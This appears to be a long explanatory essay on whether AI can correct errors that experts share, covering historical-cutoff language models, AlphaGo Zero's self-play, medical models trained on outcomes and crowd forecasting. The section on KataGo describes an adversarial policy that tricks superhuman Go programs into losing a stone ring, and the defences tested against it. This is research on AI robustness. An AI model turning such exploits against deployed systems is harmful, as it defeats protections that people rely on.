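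Qwen3-4B is only slightly larger than GPT-1900 but got more than twice as many questions right, so the number of parameters isn't the main problem. Qwen3-4B was trained on vastly more text, including modern text. This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair, since some of the questions use words or facts that nobody knew in 1900.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured this effect in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" of the same design on web pages, using the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. When they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect that much of the rest comes from badly scanned books and from the subjects old books cover.

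They also tested whether talkie could do something its sources could not have described. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best solution, it turned a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which suggests that it had some grasp of inverse operations. Developing a new theory of gravity would be far harder, although the researchers found that such models slowly improve at this test as they get larger.

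The supply of old text limits how large these models can be. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture. Newer projects have expanded the range of languages more than the size of the models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (October 2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

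Old text does give a model a better sense of its period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers mostly taken from texts of the time. On the fill-in-the-gap questions, talkie assigned the highest probability to the right answer among several options 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text did much worse than commercial ones. GPT-1900 also had to write its own answers, so weak writing may have hidden some of what it had learned.

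### How the future leaks in

A historical model is only useful for this experiment if it really knows nothing of what came later. Researchers check this by measuring how much later events surprise it. If a model gives a description the probability p, its surprise is

log₂(1/p) / length of the description in bytes

A model should give an event it has read about a higher probability and therefore a lower surprise score. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature and found that talkie's surprise scores rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models' scores were higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat.

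These averages show that the cutoffs mostly work, but a few leaked facts would barely change the averages. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws, with several wrong dates. 张 reports that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Later knowledge gets into the training text through misdated books and through material that librarians and editors added to old ones. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits from the text for TypewriterLM, their 1913 model, but they don't claim to have removed every leak. If one token in a million of talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 260,000 tokens, or about two novels, and a single popular physics book would be enough to ruin a test about relativity.

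Teaching a model to hold a conversation also leaks modern knowledge into it, because developers usually use examples written or scored by modern models. Luo and colleagues built their example answers from words in passages written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still helped write the questions.

A text collection can also leave out much of what people wrote in the period it covers. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's sources (70 million tokens), and nearly all the rest is books. Both TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he built on published in German. If such a model fails to connect two findings, one of them may be missing from its training data.

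### Did the data call for a new theory?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks better data and larger language models would not be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that nobody could have derived general relativity from the data available to Einstein, and that current language models lack the kind of reasoning that produced the theory.

He distinguishes three kinds of inference. *Induction* is inferring a general rule from many examples, and *deduction* is working out what follows from a rule. *Abduction* is proposing an explanation for something surprising. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be.

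According to Zahavy, induction could not have led to general relativity because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The discrepancy is 43 arcseconds per century, or about one twelve-millionth of a full circle per orbit. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to rebuild physics, and adding Vulcan would have been a much simpler repair.

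Zahavy argues that deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction needs premises. Einstein's most important premise was the *equivalence principle*, according to which gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough space. He reached it by imagining a person in free fall and, later, a physicist in an elevator accelerating through empty space. Zahavy believes this kind of abduction depends on imagining physical experience, which a model trained only on text cannot do. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in.

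According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can invent a cause for which no words exist yet. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses the similar question of whether some discoveries require changing the whole range of possible explanations.

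Zahavy is right that Mercury's orbit was a weak signal, but a language model learns from what people wrote about the orbits as well as from the positions of the planets. Astronomers discussed Mercury's anomaly for decades and recorded their failed searches for Vulcan, so the problem was much more prominent in their writing than its size, one part in twelve million, would suggest.

The argument also fits general relativity better than the other discoveries that Hla tested. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity and quantum theory both responded to observations that physicists knew they could not easily explain. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for differences in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, and found none. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists kept the ether and assumed that something was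 hiding its effects. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to cancel the expected difference.

This makes the test hard to grade. Lorentz's finished theory predicts the same measurements as special relativity, so no experiment of the time could distinguish them, just as the appraisers' estimates could not distinguish the two possible weights of the ox. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it explains the same results without an ether that nobody can detect. A model that invented Lorentz's contraction would have reasoned as well as one of the best physicists of the time and still shared his mistaken belief in the ether.

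Zahavy concedes that a model could plausibly notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's idea of absolute time, and that it could derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. Noticing the conflict would give the model reason to doubt the experts, even without a replacement theory.

The concession about Einstein's assumptions weakens Hassabis's version of the test. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a complete collection of text up to 1911 would contain the step that Zahavy thinks a model can't take. The remaining work was mainly finding the right mathematics, which took Einstein several years, during which he made a serious error. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find and remove errors of this kind. A model that passed the 1911 test would have done something remarkable without refuting Zahavy's claim, which a 1900 cutoff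 would test much better.

Zahavy's central claim, that only imagined physical experience can supply such premises, rests on how Einstein described his own thinking. That account shows how one person found the theory, but it doesn't rule out other ways. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that the limit is still debated, because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates hypotheses, but those hypotheses did not overturn a basic theory. AI has also overturned a belief in mathematics without any error signal, since every known arrangement of points agreed with Erdős. However, Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

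### Predicting the planets without finding gravity

Experiments with simulated planets support the part of Zahavy's argument about induction. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* trained a model on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions, and the model predicted orbits accurately. GPT-1900 was trained on about the same number of tokens for all subjects combined.

To find out whether the model's predictions relied on Newton's laws, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that already used something like gravity should need only a few examples to predict the other forces, but this one predicted them badly. They then searched for a formula that described its answers, and found a different and meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

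This model's data came from a simulation that followed Newton's laws exactly, so no expert had misled it. So if GPT-1900 fails to find relativity, we can't assume that it failed because it was imitating the physicists in its training data.

The model that Liu and colleagues limited to recent positions did learn Newton's forces. But hindsight helped here too, because the researchers already knew that Newton's laws need only a planet's current and previous positions to determine the next one, over a short enough time step. Someone who had never heard of Newton would have had little reason to prefer this model to the one that fitted ellipses, although a researcher might try such a simple restriction anyway.

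In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see accurate prediction without a theory as a wider trend. Early AI programs for physics searched data for explicit formulas, while the most successful recent ones predict protein shapes or the weather without producing an explicit law. Their table of discoveries lists AI examples of new solutions and new equations, but has a question mark under new mathematical frameworks. They attribute the trend to what people choose to build, not to anything inherent in AI.

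Shalyt and colleagues also argue that an AI system that only makes predictions cannot go through a scientific crisis. When its predictions fail, its developers retrain it, because it contains no stated principle that anyone could reject. It need not inherit the experts' theory, which is an advantage if the theory is wrong, but its predictions don't show the experts which of their beliefs to give up. Shalyt and colleagues want AI systems that pose the right questions and pursue risky hypotheses long enough to test them.

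### What a fair test would need

A fair test requires a model capable of deriving relativity if the old books contain enough to do so. Researchers could check its ability by first giving it problems that physicists of its own time had already solved, with the solutions removed from its training text. If it can't solve those, its failure to find relativity isn't evidence that the books contained too little. One way to strengthen such a model without more old text would be to train it on mathematical problems that a proof checker can mark, since the marks would give it no information about light or gravity.

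Prompt writers should describe observations without saying which assumption is wrong, and should mix in ordinary results that turned out not to matter. The model should give only one answer, so that nobody can pick the best of 200 answers. Researchers should also record separately whether the model rejects the old theory and whether it finds the new one. The Einstein Test gives credit only for finding the new theory, but a model that had identified the ether as a probable mistake in 1900 would have outperformed most experts on that question.

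Testing an AI in an invented world avoids the problem of hindsight, because its rules don't appear in any book. *An AI scientist benchmark* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes putting an AI scientist called Albert into virtual worlds with hidden rules. Albert has up to 24 hours to act and take measurements with simulated instruments, and then must give its best theory. These worlds have no experts who share an error, but researchers could simulate them by writing a library of textbooks that all defend the same false rule.

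The test should also include cases in which the old theory was right, because otherwise a model that always rejects the consensus would score well. For example, Uranus and Mercury both strayed from their predicted paths, and Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet each time. He was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. A model that rejected Newton's theory both times would also be right once and wrong once. To do better, a model would have to use what astronomers knew at the time to distinguish the two cases.

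## What changes when a model learns from outcomes instead of expert opinions?

A model trained on old physics books learns to write what physicists wrote, so it can reject the ether only by going against its training. A model trained to predict outcomes, such as who won a game, how much a patient's knee hurt, or whether an event took place, isn't rewarded for agreeing with experts who were wrong about them.

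The clearest comparison comes from the board game Go, because researchers at DeepMind trained the same kind of network in both ways.

### Two ways to learn Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from human games and then played against itself.

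AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, saw no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it started from random moves and the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of who will win, between −1 and +1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones deserve attention. This search produces a second and usually better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

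(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The first part rewards the network for predicting the winner, and the second for preferring the moves that the search preferred. So it isn't quite true that AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses alone, since it also learned from its own search. But the search relies only on the rules and on the network itself, so no human opinion enters at any point.

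For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online server. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero's network reached 51.3% after 40 days. The human-trained network was still the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of self-play training.

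After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It is harder to say how much self-play contributed, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When the researchers compared designs using the same training games, two improvements each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of the version that beat Lee, so the design may account for most of the difference.

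AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same learning method and network design, though it started from human games and had some hand-made features. Zero was rated 327 points higher and won their match 89–11. But Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0, so a program can evidently start by imitating people and still surpass all of them if later training rewards it for winning.

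Some of what these programs found contradicted what professionals taught. Teachers had long warned students against invading a corner early at the "3-3 point", three lines from each edge, because it gives the opponent a strong position facing the centre. AlphaGo Master often played this early invasion, and professionals now play it routinely. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences but later played previously unknown variants more often.

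All errors in Go are inference gaps, since the rules determine the value of every position. Nobody can calculate all of these values, but self-play produces games that no human has tried, and the rules can be used to check who won each one.

### What professionals changed

If AlphaGo exposed errors that professionals shared, their play should have improved once they could study with programs like it. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 5.8 million professional moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a free program that also learned by self-play, to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If a move leaves a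 player with a 52% chance of winning and KataGo's choice would have left 55%, the move scores 97.

KataGo's scores for professional Go players' openings hardly changed for 66 years, even though the players studied one another's games and reviewed their own with their opponents. The scores then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. This is roughly the pattern a shared error would produce.

Players also became more willing to try new moves. Shin and colleagues identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their database, and after AlphaGo this move came sooner than the earlier trend would suggest. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, they found that ordinary moves improved by 0.60 percentage points and these new moves by 1.11. Even small losses add up, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. On average, a new move was 0.61 points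 worse than an ordinary one before AlphaGo and only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Memorising the computer's moves can't explain all of the professionals' improvement. When the researchers dropped the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest showed a similar improvement. Play also improved right after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, and between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game is new. However, players may have absorbed general habits from the programs without understanding the reasons for them.

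The larger worry is that professionals learn from KataGo and KataGo also scores their moves. Professionals who copy its choices will score better whether or not those choices are sound. KataGo is so much stronger than any human that it is usually right, but when it misjudges a position, a player who judges it correctly will score worse.

Other measurements suggest a less dramatic change. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games played since 1600 and measured how much the mix of opening moves changed from year to year. The rate jumped in 2018 but soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived. This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves of each game, and a low rate of change may only mean that players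 have settled into new habits.

AlphaGo also may not be the only reason professional play changed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals now leave more of these connected fights unresolved than they used to. The measure peaked between 2016 and 2019, but it had begun to rise around 2008, when Go programs were improving and still far below professional level.

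Professionals now train with KataGo every day, and according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, many players and fans find the resulting style uniform and repetitive. Players used to get their shared opinions from teachers and now increasingly get them from KataGo, which is an improvement only where KataGo's evaluations are correct.

### An error that the programs share

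KataGo had a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy for its response to any position. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker otherwise plays terribly and loses to human amateurs.

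People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, ranks one level below the top amateur grade, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*. Playing without a computer's help on a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

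Other programs make the same mistake. Human players have used the ring attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, which come from different teams. These programs are among the strongest players in the world, but they share an error that amateurs can easily learn to avoid. A vote among them would therefore offer little protection, just as polling more biologists did not correct the chromosome count.

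Learning from outcomes didn't prevent this because a program is trained only on the outcomes of games it plays. In self-play, both sides have the same habits and misjudgements. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, such attacks rarely happen and neither side loses by ignoring them.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences.

| Defence | Result against newly trained attackers |
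|---|---|
| KataGo practises from hand-made ring positions | Lost 56% of games at a very high search setting |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | Lost 81% at a moderate setting to one attacker, but 4% at a higher one; lost 42% at a very high setting to another |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | Lost 78% at a very high setting |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in their training and made new attacks harder to find. However, a slightly different ring was usually enough to beat the program again, even though the differences hardly matter to a human. Training against the ring also didn't protect KataGo from an unrelated attack, in which it gives away two stones for no good reason. That attack won 91% of games at a moderate setting.

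The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from convolutional networks, which most Go programs use. These networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might have trouble following a long ring. A program with a different kind of network had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, although they haven't tested that directly. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, which would supply outcomes from positions that a program never reaches on its own.

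### Asking patients instead of radiologists

Medicine has no rulebook that determines the right answer, but patients can report how they feel. Emma Pierson, David Cutler and colleagues (2021) used such reports to study knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually wears down.

Doctors commonly judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 based on features such as bony growths and the narrowing of the joint. Researchers in England developed the grade in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. The additional pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may miss some of the damage.

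To find out, the researchers took X-rays from a large American study of knee osteoarthritis in which patients also completed questionnaires about their pain. They trained a neural network to predict a knee's pain score from its X-ray, without using the radiologist's grade as an input. Then they tested it on patients who were not in the training data and calculated how much of the racial gap in pain remained after adjusting for each measure of severity.

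The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the gap, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. If the gap were 10 points on a pain scale, it would shrink to 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and to 5.7 among patients with the same network score. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. Much of the pain that doctors might have attributed to causes outside the knee was therefore associated with something visible in the X-ray.

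A network trained on the grade could not have found this. Suppose two knees have identical bony growths and joint spaces, but one also has a subtle change that causes pain. A radiologist following the grading rules gives both a 2. Training rewards the network for doing the same, and using the subtle change would only make its output match the radiologists' grades less well. Adding grades from more radiologists would not help, because they all follow the same rules. The pain scores contain the missing information because the two patients answer the questionnaire differently.

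The choice of patients also mattered. When the researchers trained the network on a group of the same size without Black patients, it explained less of the racial gap. Outcome labels can only correct an error if the data include the people it affects, because a training set that leaves out a group has few examples of any damage that is more common in that group.

The network might have recognised patients' race from their X-rays and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. This is a serious possibility, because Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural networks can identify race from several kinds of medical images, even when doctors can't see how. A good test is to compare the two knees of the same person. Race, income and stress are the same for both, so if the network can predict which knee hurts more, it must be using something about the knee.

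Pain is also an imperfect measure of disease, and the network left most of the variation in pain between patients unexplained. But a patient who reports pain is describing a consequence of the disease, like the person who tastes the cake in Silver and Sutton's example.

### Who gets tested for a heart attack

In the knee study, everyone had both an X-ray and a pain score. Hospital records are rarely so complete, because doctors test only some patients. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer dealt with this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack.

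Tests for blocked heart arteries are expensive, and some carry risks. In a stress test, doctors watch the heart while it works hard, and in a catheterization they thread a thin tube into its arteries. The tests are useful mainly if they find a blockage that doctors can treat with a stent, which props the artery open, or with bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore trained a model on tested patients' records, as they stood on arrival, to predict who would later have one of these treatments. They used emergency visits to one large hospital and checked the main results against national data from Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people.

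They found that doctors tested both too much and too little. Doctors tested many patients the model rated low-risk, and these tests almost never led to treatment. This result is fairly secure because the outcomes of those tests are on record. Doctors also left many patients the model rated high-risk untested, but there is no record of what a test would have found in those patients.

An outcome label exists only where somebody chose to look, and experts don't choose at random. This is called the problem of *selective labels*. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but 200 of them are pale and sweating, which nobody writes down. Doctors test those 200 and find a blockage in 40. Of the 800 they send home, 16 have one.

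| | Patients | With a blockage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Not tested | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

A model trained only on tested patients will estimate a 20% risk for all 1,000. The doctors will then appear to have carelessly sent home 800 high-risk patients, when in fact they saw something that was not in the model's data.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer approached this in two ways. First, they followed what happened to the untested patients over the next weeks. The patients whom the model rated high-risk had heart attacks and other serious heart problems, or died, often enough that a test would have been recommended under clinical guidelines. If the doctors had good reasons for not testing these patients, they should have been fine. The researchers excluded patients who were probably too frail for treatment, since a doctor may sensibly choose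 not to test for a condition that won't be treated.

Later events still don't prove that testing would have helped, so the researchers also compared emergency shifts that differed widely in how often staff ordered tests. Patients don't choose a shift by how readily its staff order tests, so those who arrive on different shifts should be similar on average. Among patients with high predicted risk, those who arrived during high-testing shifts were less likely to die. Among patients with low predicted risk, more testing brought no such benefit. Unrecorded signs such as sweating can't easily explain the difference, because the comparison relies on which shift patients happened to arrive on rather than on which patients doctors chose to test.

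Doctors test the wrong patients, which suggests that they misjudge the risk itself. If they were just too cautious or too eager to earn fees, they would test too many patients at every level of risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors rely on too few facts about each patient and give too much weight to symptoms that fit the popular picture of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Doctors are likely to share this error, since they learn the same picture in training.

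### When experts never look

Comparing shifts works only if similar patients sometimes get the test and sometimes don't. If every doctor sends a certain kind of patient home without the test, the records contain no results for such patients, and a statistical correction has no data to use. The same data is missing in Go when no program ever attacks a ring. A belief that all experts share is especially likely to cause this gap, because no one doubts it enough to run the test.

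*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes filling such gaps with the experts' judgments. It studies a hotline for reports of child abuse, where call workers decide whether a social worker should visit the family. The method first trains a model to predict these decisions, then estimates whether each prediction rests on the past decisions of many call workers or just a few. Where the prediction is confident and many workers support it, the method uses the experts' decision as the training label. Everywhere else, it uses the recorded outcome.

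This helped the model to identify high-risk cases that the recorded outcome had missed, but the method relies on experts being right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a false belief, and that it's impossible to tell from the records alone whether they do. Their method is therefore reasonable when experts are reliable and the recorded outcomes are incomplete, but it would put a shared error back into the training data. For example, if doctors never tested a certain group of patients because they all wrongly believed that its members don't have heart attacks, the method would treat the doctors' agreement as evidence of low risk.

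### Measuring the wrong outcome

The hotline data have a second fault. The call workers wanted to know whether the child was in danger, but the recorded outcome was whether the authorities later removed the child from home. Some children in danger are better off if the family gets help and stays together. A model trained on removals would give these children low scores. A label like removal is a *proxy*, a recorded outcome that stands in for what people care about.

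The best-known case of a flawed proxy is a commercial program that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients with complex conditions for extra care. The program predicted each patient's treatment costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that this assumption fails for Black patients, who tend to receive less care than equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

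The program predicted costs quite accurately, so testing it against its own labels would not have revealed the problem. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped either, just as more appraisers could not correct the faulty table. The researchers could find the error because they had other measurements, including each patient's blood tests and number of chronic illnesses.

Recorded costs depend on which patients could get an appointment and what doctors decided to do for them, so expert judgment can enter an outcome label unnoticed. The heart-attack study has a mild form of this problem, since a doctor decides who gets a stent and may implant one that the patient didn't need. This is one reason the comparison of deaths across shifts is valuable.

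### Signals that doctors were not using

Recent medical models have continued to extract useful information from tests that doctors already order. Changxin Lai, Natalia Trayanova and colleagues (2025) studied hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that sometimes causes sudden death. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart back into rhythm, but doctors have trouble telling which patients need one. The researchers trained a model called MAARS on whether patients later had a life-threatening heart rhythm disturbance, using medical records and MRI scans that show scarring in the heart as inputs. Clinical guidelines take some account of the amount of scarring but use little else from these scans.

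If we pick one patient who later had such a disturbance and one who did not, MAARS gives the first a higher risk score 89% of the time. For patients at a different hospital, the figure was 81%. Guessing would score 50%, and the guidelines scored 22 to 30 percentage points lower than MAARS at the second hospital. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the 81% could plausibly be as low as 69%. The scans and records therefore contain information about risk that the guidelines miss. A randomized trial would need to test whether giving defibrillators to the patients MAARS selects would save more lives.

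Sleep clinics record a patient's brain waves, heartbeat and breathing overnight, mostly to diagnose sleep disorders. Rahul Thapa, James Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SleepFM on about 585,000 hours of these recordings, then used later medical records to teach it which patients developed which diseases. From a single night's sleep, it could predict 130 conditions with reasonable accuracy. Given two patients, it correctly identified which would die sooner 84% of the time, and it did about as well for dementia. Age accounts for part of this, but SleepFM outperformed a model given only basic facts such as age and sex.

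The prediction of death is more trustworthy than the prediction of dementia, because official records include almost every death but include dementia only if the patient saw a doctor who looked for it. The training data label patients with unnoticed dementia as healthy, so the model learns to classify similar patients as healthy too.

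## Can an AI forecaster beat a crowd that is wrong together?

Hospital records contain test results only for the patients doctors chose to test. Forecasts of public events are easier to grade. If people forecast whether a country will hold an election by June, anyone can see in July who was right, and the result doesn't depend on what the forecasters believed. An AI can learn from thousands of such results, including those that surprised the crowd.

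### Why a crowd of good reasoners can be too cautious

Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to launch a product this year or cancel it. Five forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence, such as a supplier's order or a job advertisement. Each piece is twice as likely to turn up if the launch is coming as if it isn't, so it has a *likelihood ratio* of 2. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster multiplies the starting odds of 1:1 by 2 to get 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. The average of the five forecasts is therefore also 67%.

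Somebody who had seen all five pieces of evidence would double the odds five times, to 32:1, or a probability of 97%. With ten such forecasters, the average would still be 67%, but the pooled evidence would support 99.9%.

Each forecaster in this crowd has reasoned soundly but lacks the evidence that the others found, which makes all of them too cautious in the same direction. An AI that can read all five documents has the facts and only needs to combine them.

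A statistician who sees only the forecasts can try *extremizing*, which means pushing the average away from 50%. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. A power of 5 turns 2:1 into 32:1, which is exactly right here. But the right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters have in common, and the statistician can't tell that from their forecasts.

| What the five forecasters have | Average forecast | Extremized forecast | What the evidence supports |
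|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate pieces of evidence | 67% | 97% | 97% |
| The same sound report | 67% | 97% | 67% |
| The same mistaken report, worth nothing | 67% | 97% | 50% |

When everyone relies on the same mistaken report, extremizing makes the crowd far more confident in its error. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the company cancels the product, the average forecast scores 0.44 and the extremized one 0.94.

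### Separating bias, information and noise

Once the outcomes are known, researchers can estimate how much of a crowd's error its members share. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions about world events. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed their forecasts in *Bias, Information, Noise*.

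In their model, each event depends on a total Z\*, the sum of all the signals for and against it, and it happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster works from an imperfect version of this total, Z. Both follow bell curves, and Z\* has a variance of 1. Then

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

They explain the difference between information, noise and bias with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say either 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects information. A forecaster who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% instead of 25%, which is bias.

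The researchers arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and looked mainly at forecasts made 30 days before the result. The untrained volunteers expected too much change, with a bias of 0.46. For events that happen 19% of the time, a bias of this size would by itself raise the average forecast to 33%.

Other volunteers, chosen at random, had completed a tutorial on probability that warned them about common biases. Their bias was 0.45. The training made forecasts more accurate, but mostly by reducing noise. Working in teams reduced the shared error more, lowering the bias of trained forecasters from 0.42 to 0.31. The best results came from *superforecasters*, the top 2% of each year's participants, whom the organisers put in teams together. Their bias was −0.09, compared with 0.22 for ordinary trained teams on the same questions. The organisers had picked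 superforecasters because their earlier forecasts matched outcomes, which helped to filter out people with the common bias.

Satopää and colleagues later compared ways of combining forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, as the ox example suggests. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, also reduced bias and drew more information out of the crowd. A market price is therefore harder for an AI to beat than a simple average.

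### Finding the people who know better

A crowd sometimes contains a minority who know why the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find them. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes, probably because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help, since both sides were about equally confident.

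In their method, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree, and people who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered, so both groups predicted many "yes" answers. The actual share of "yes" answers was lower than the average prediction, which made "no" the *surprisingly popular* answer.

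The predictions matter because votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer. The paper constructs two questions on which perfectly rational people would give the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Their predictions about other people would differ between the two questions, which is enough to tell the questions apart.

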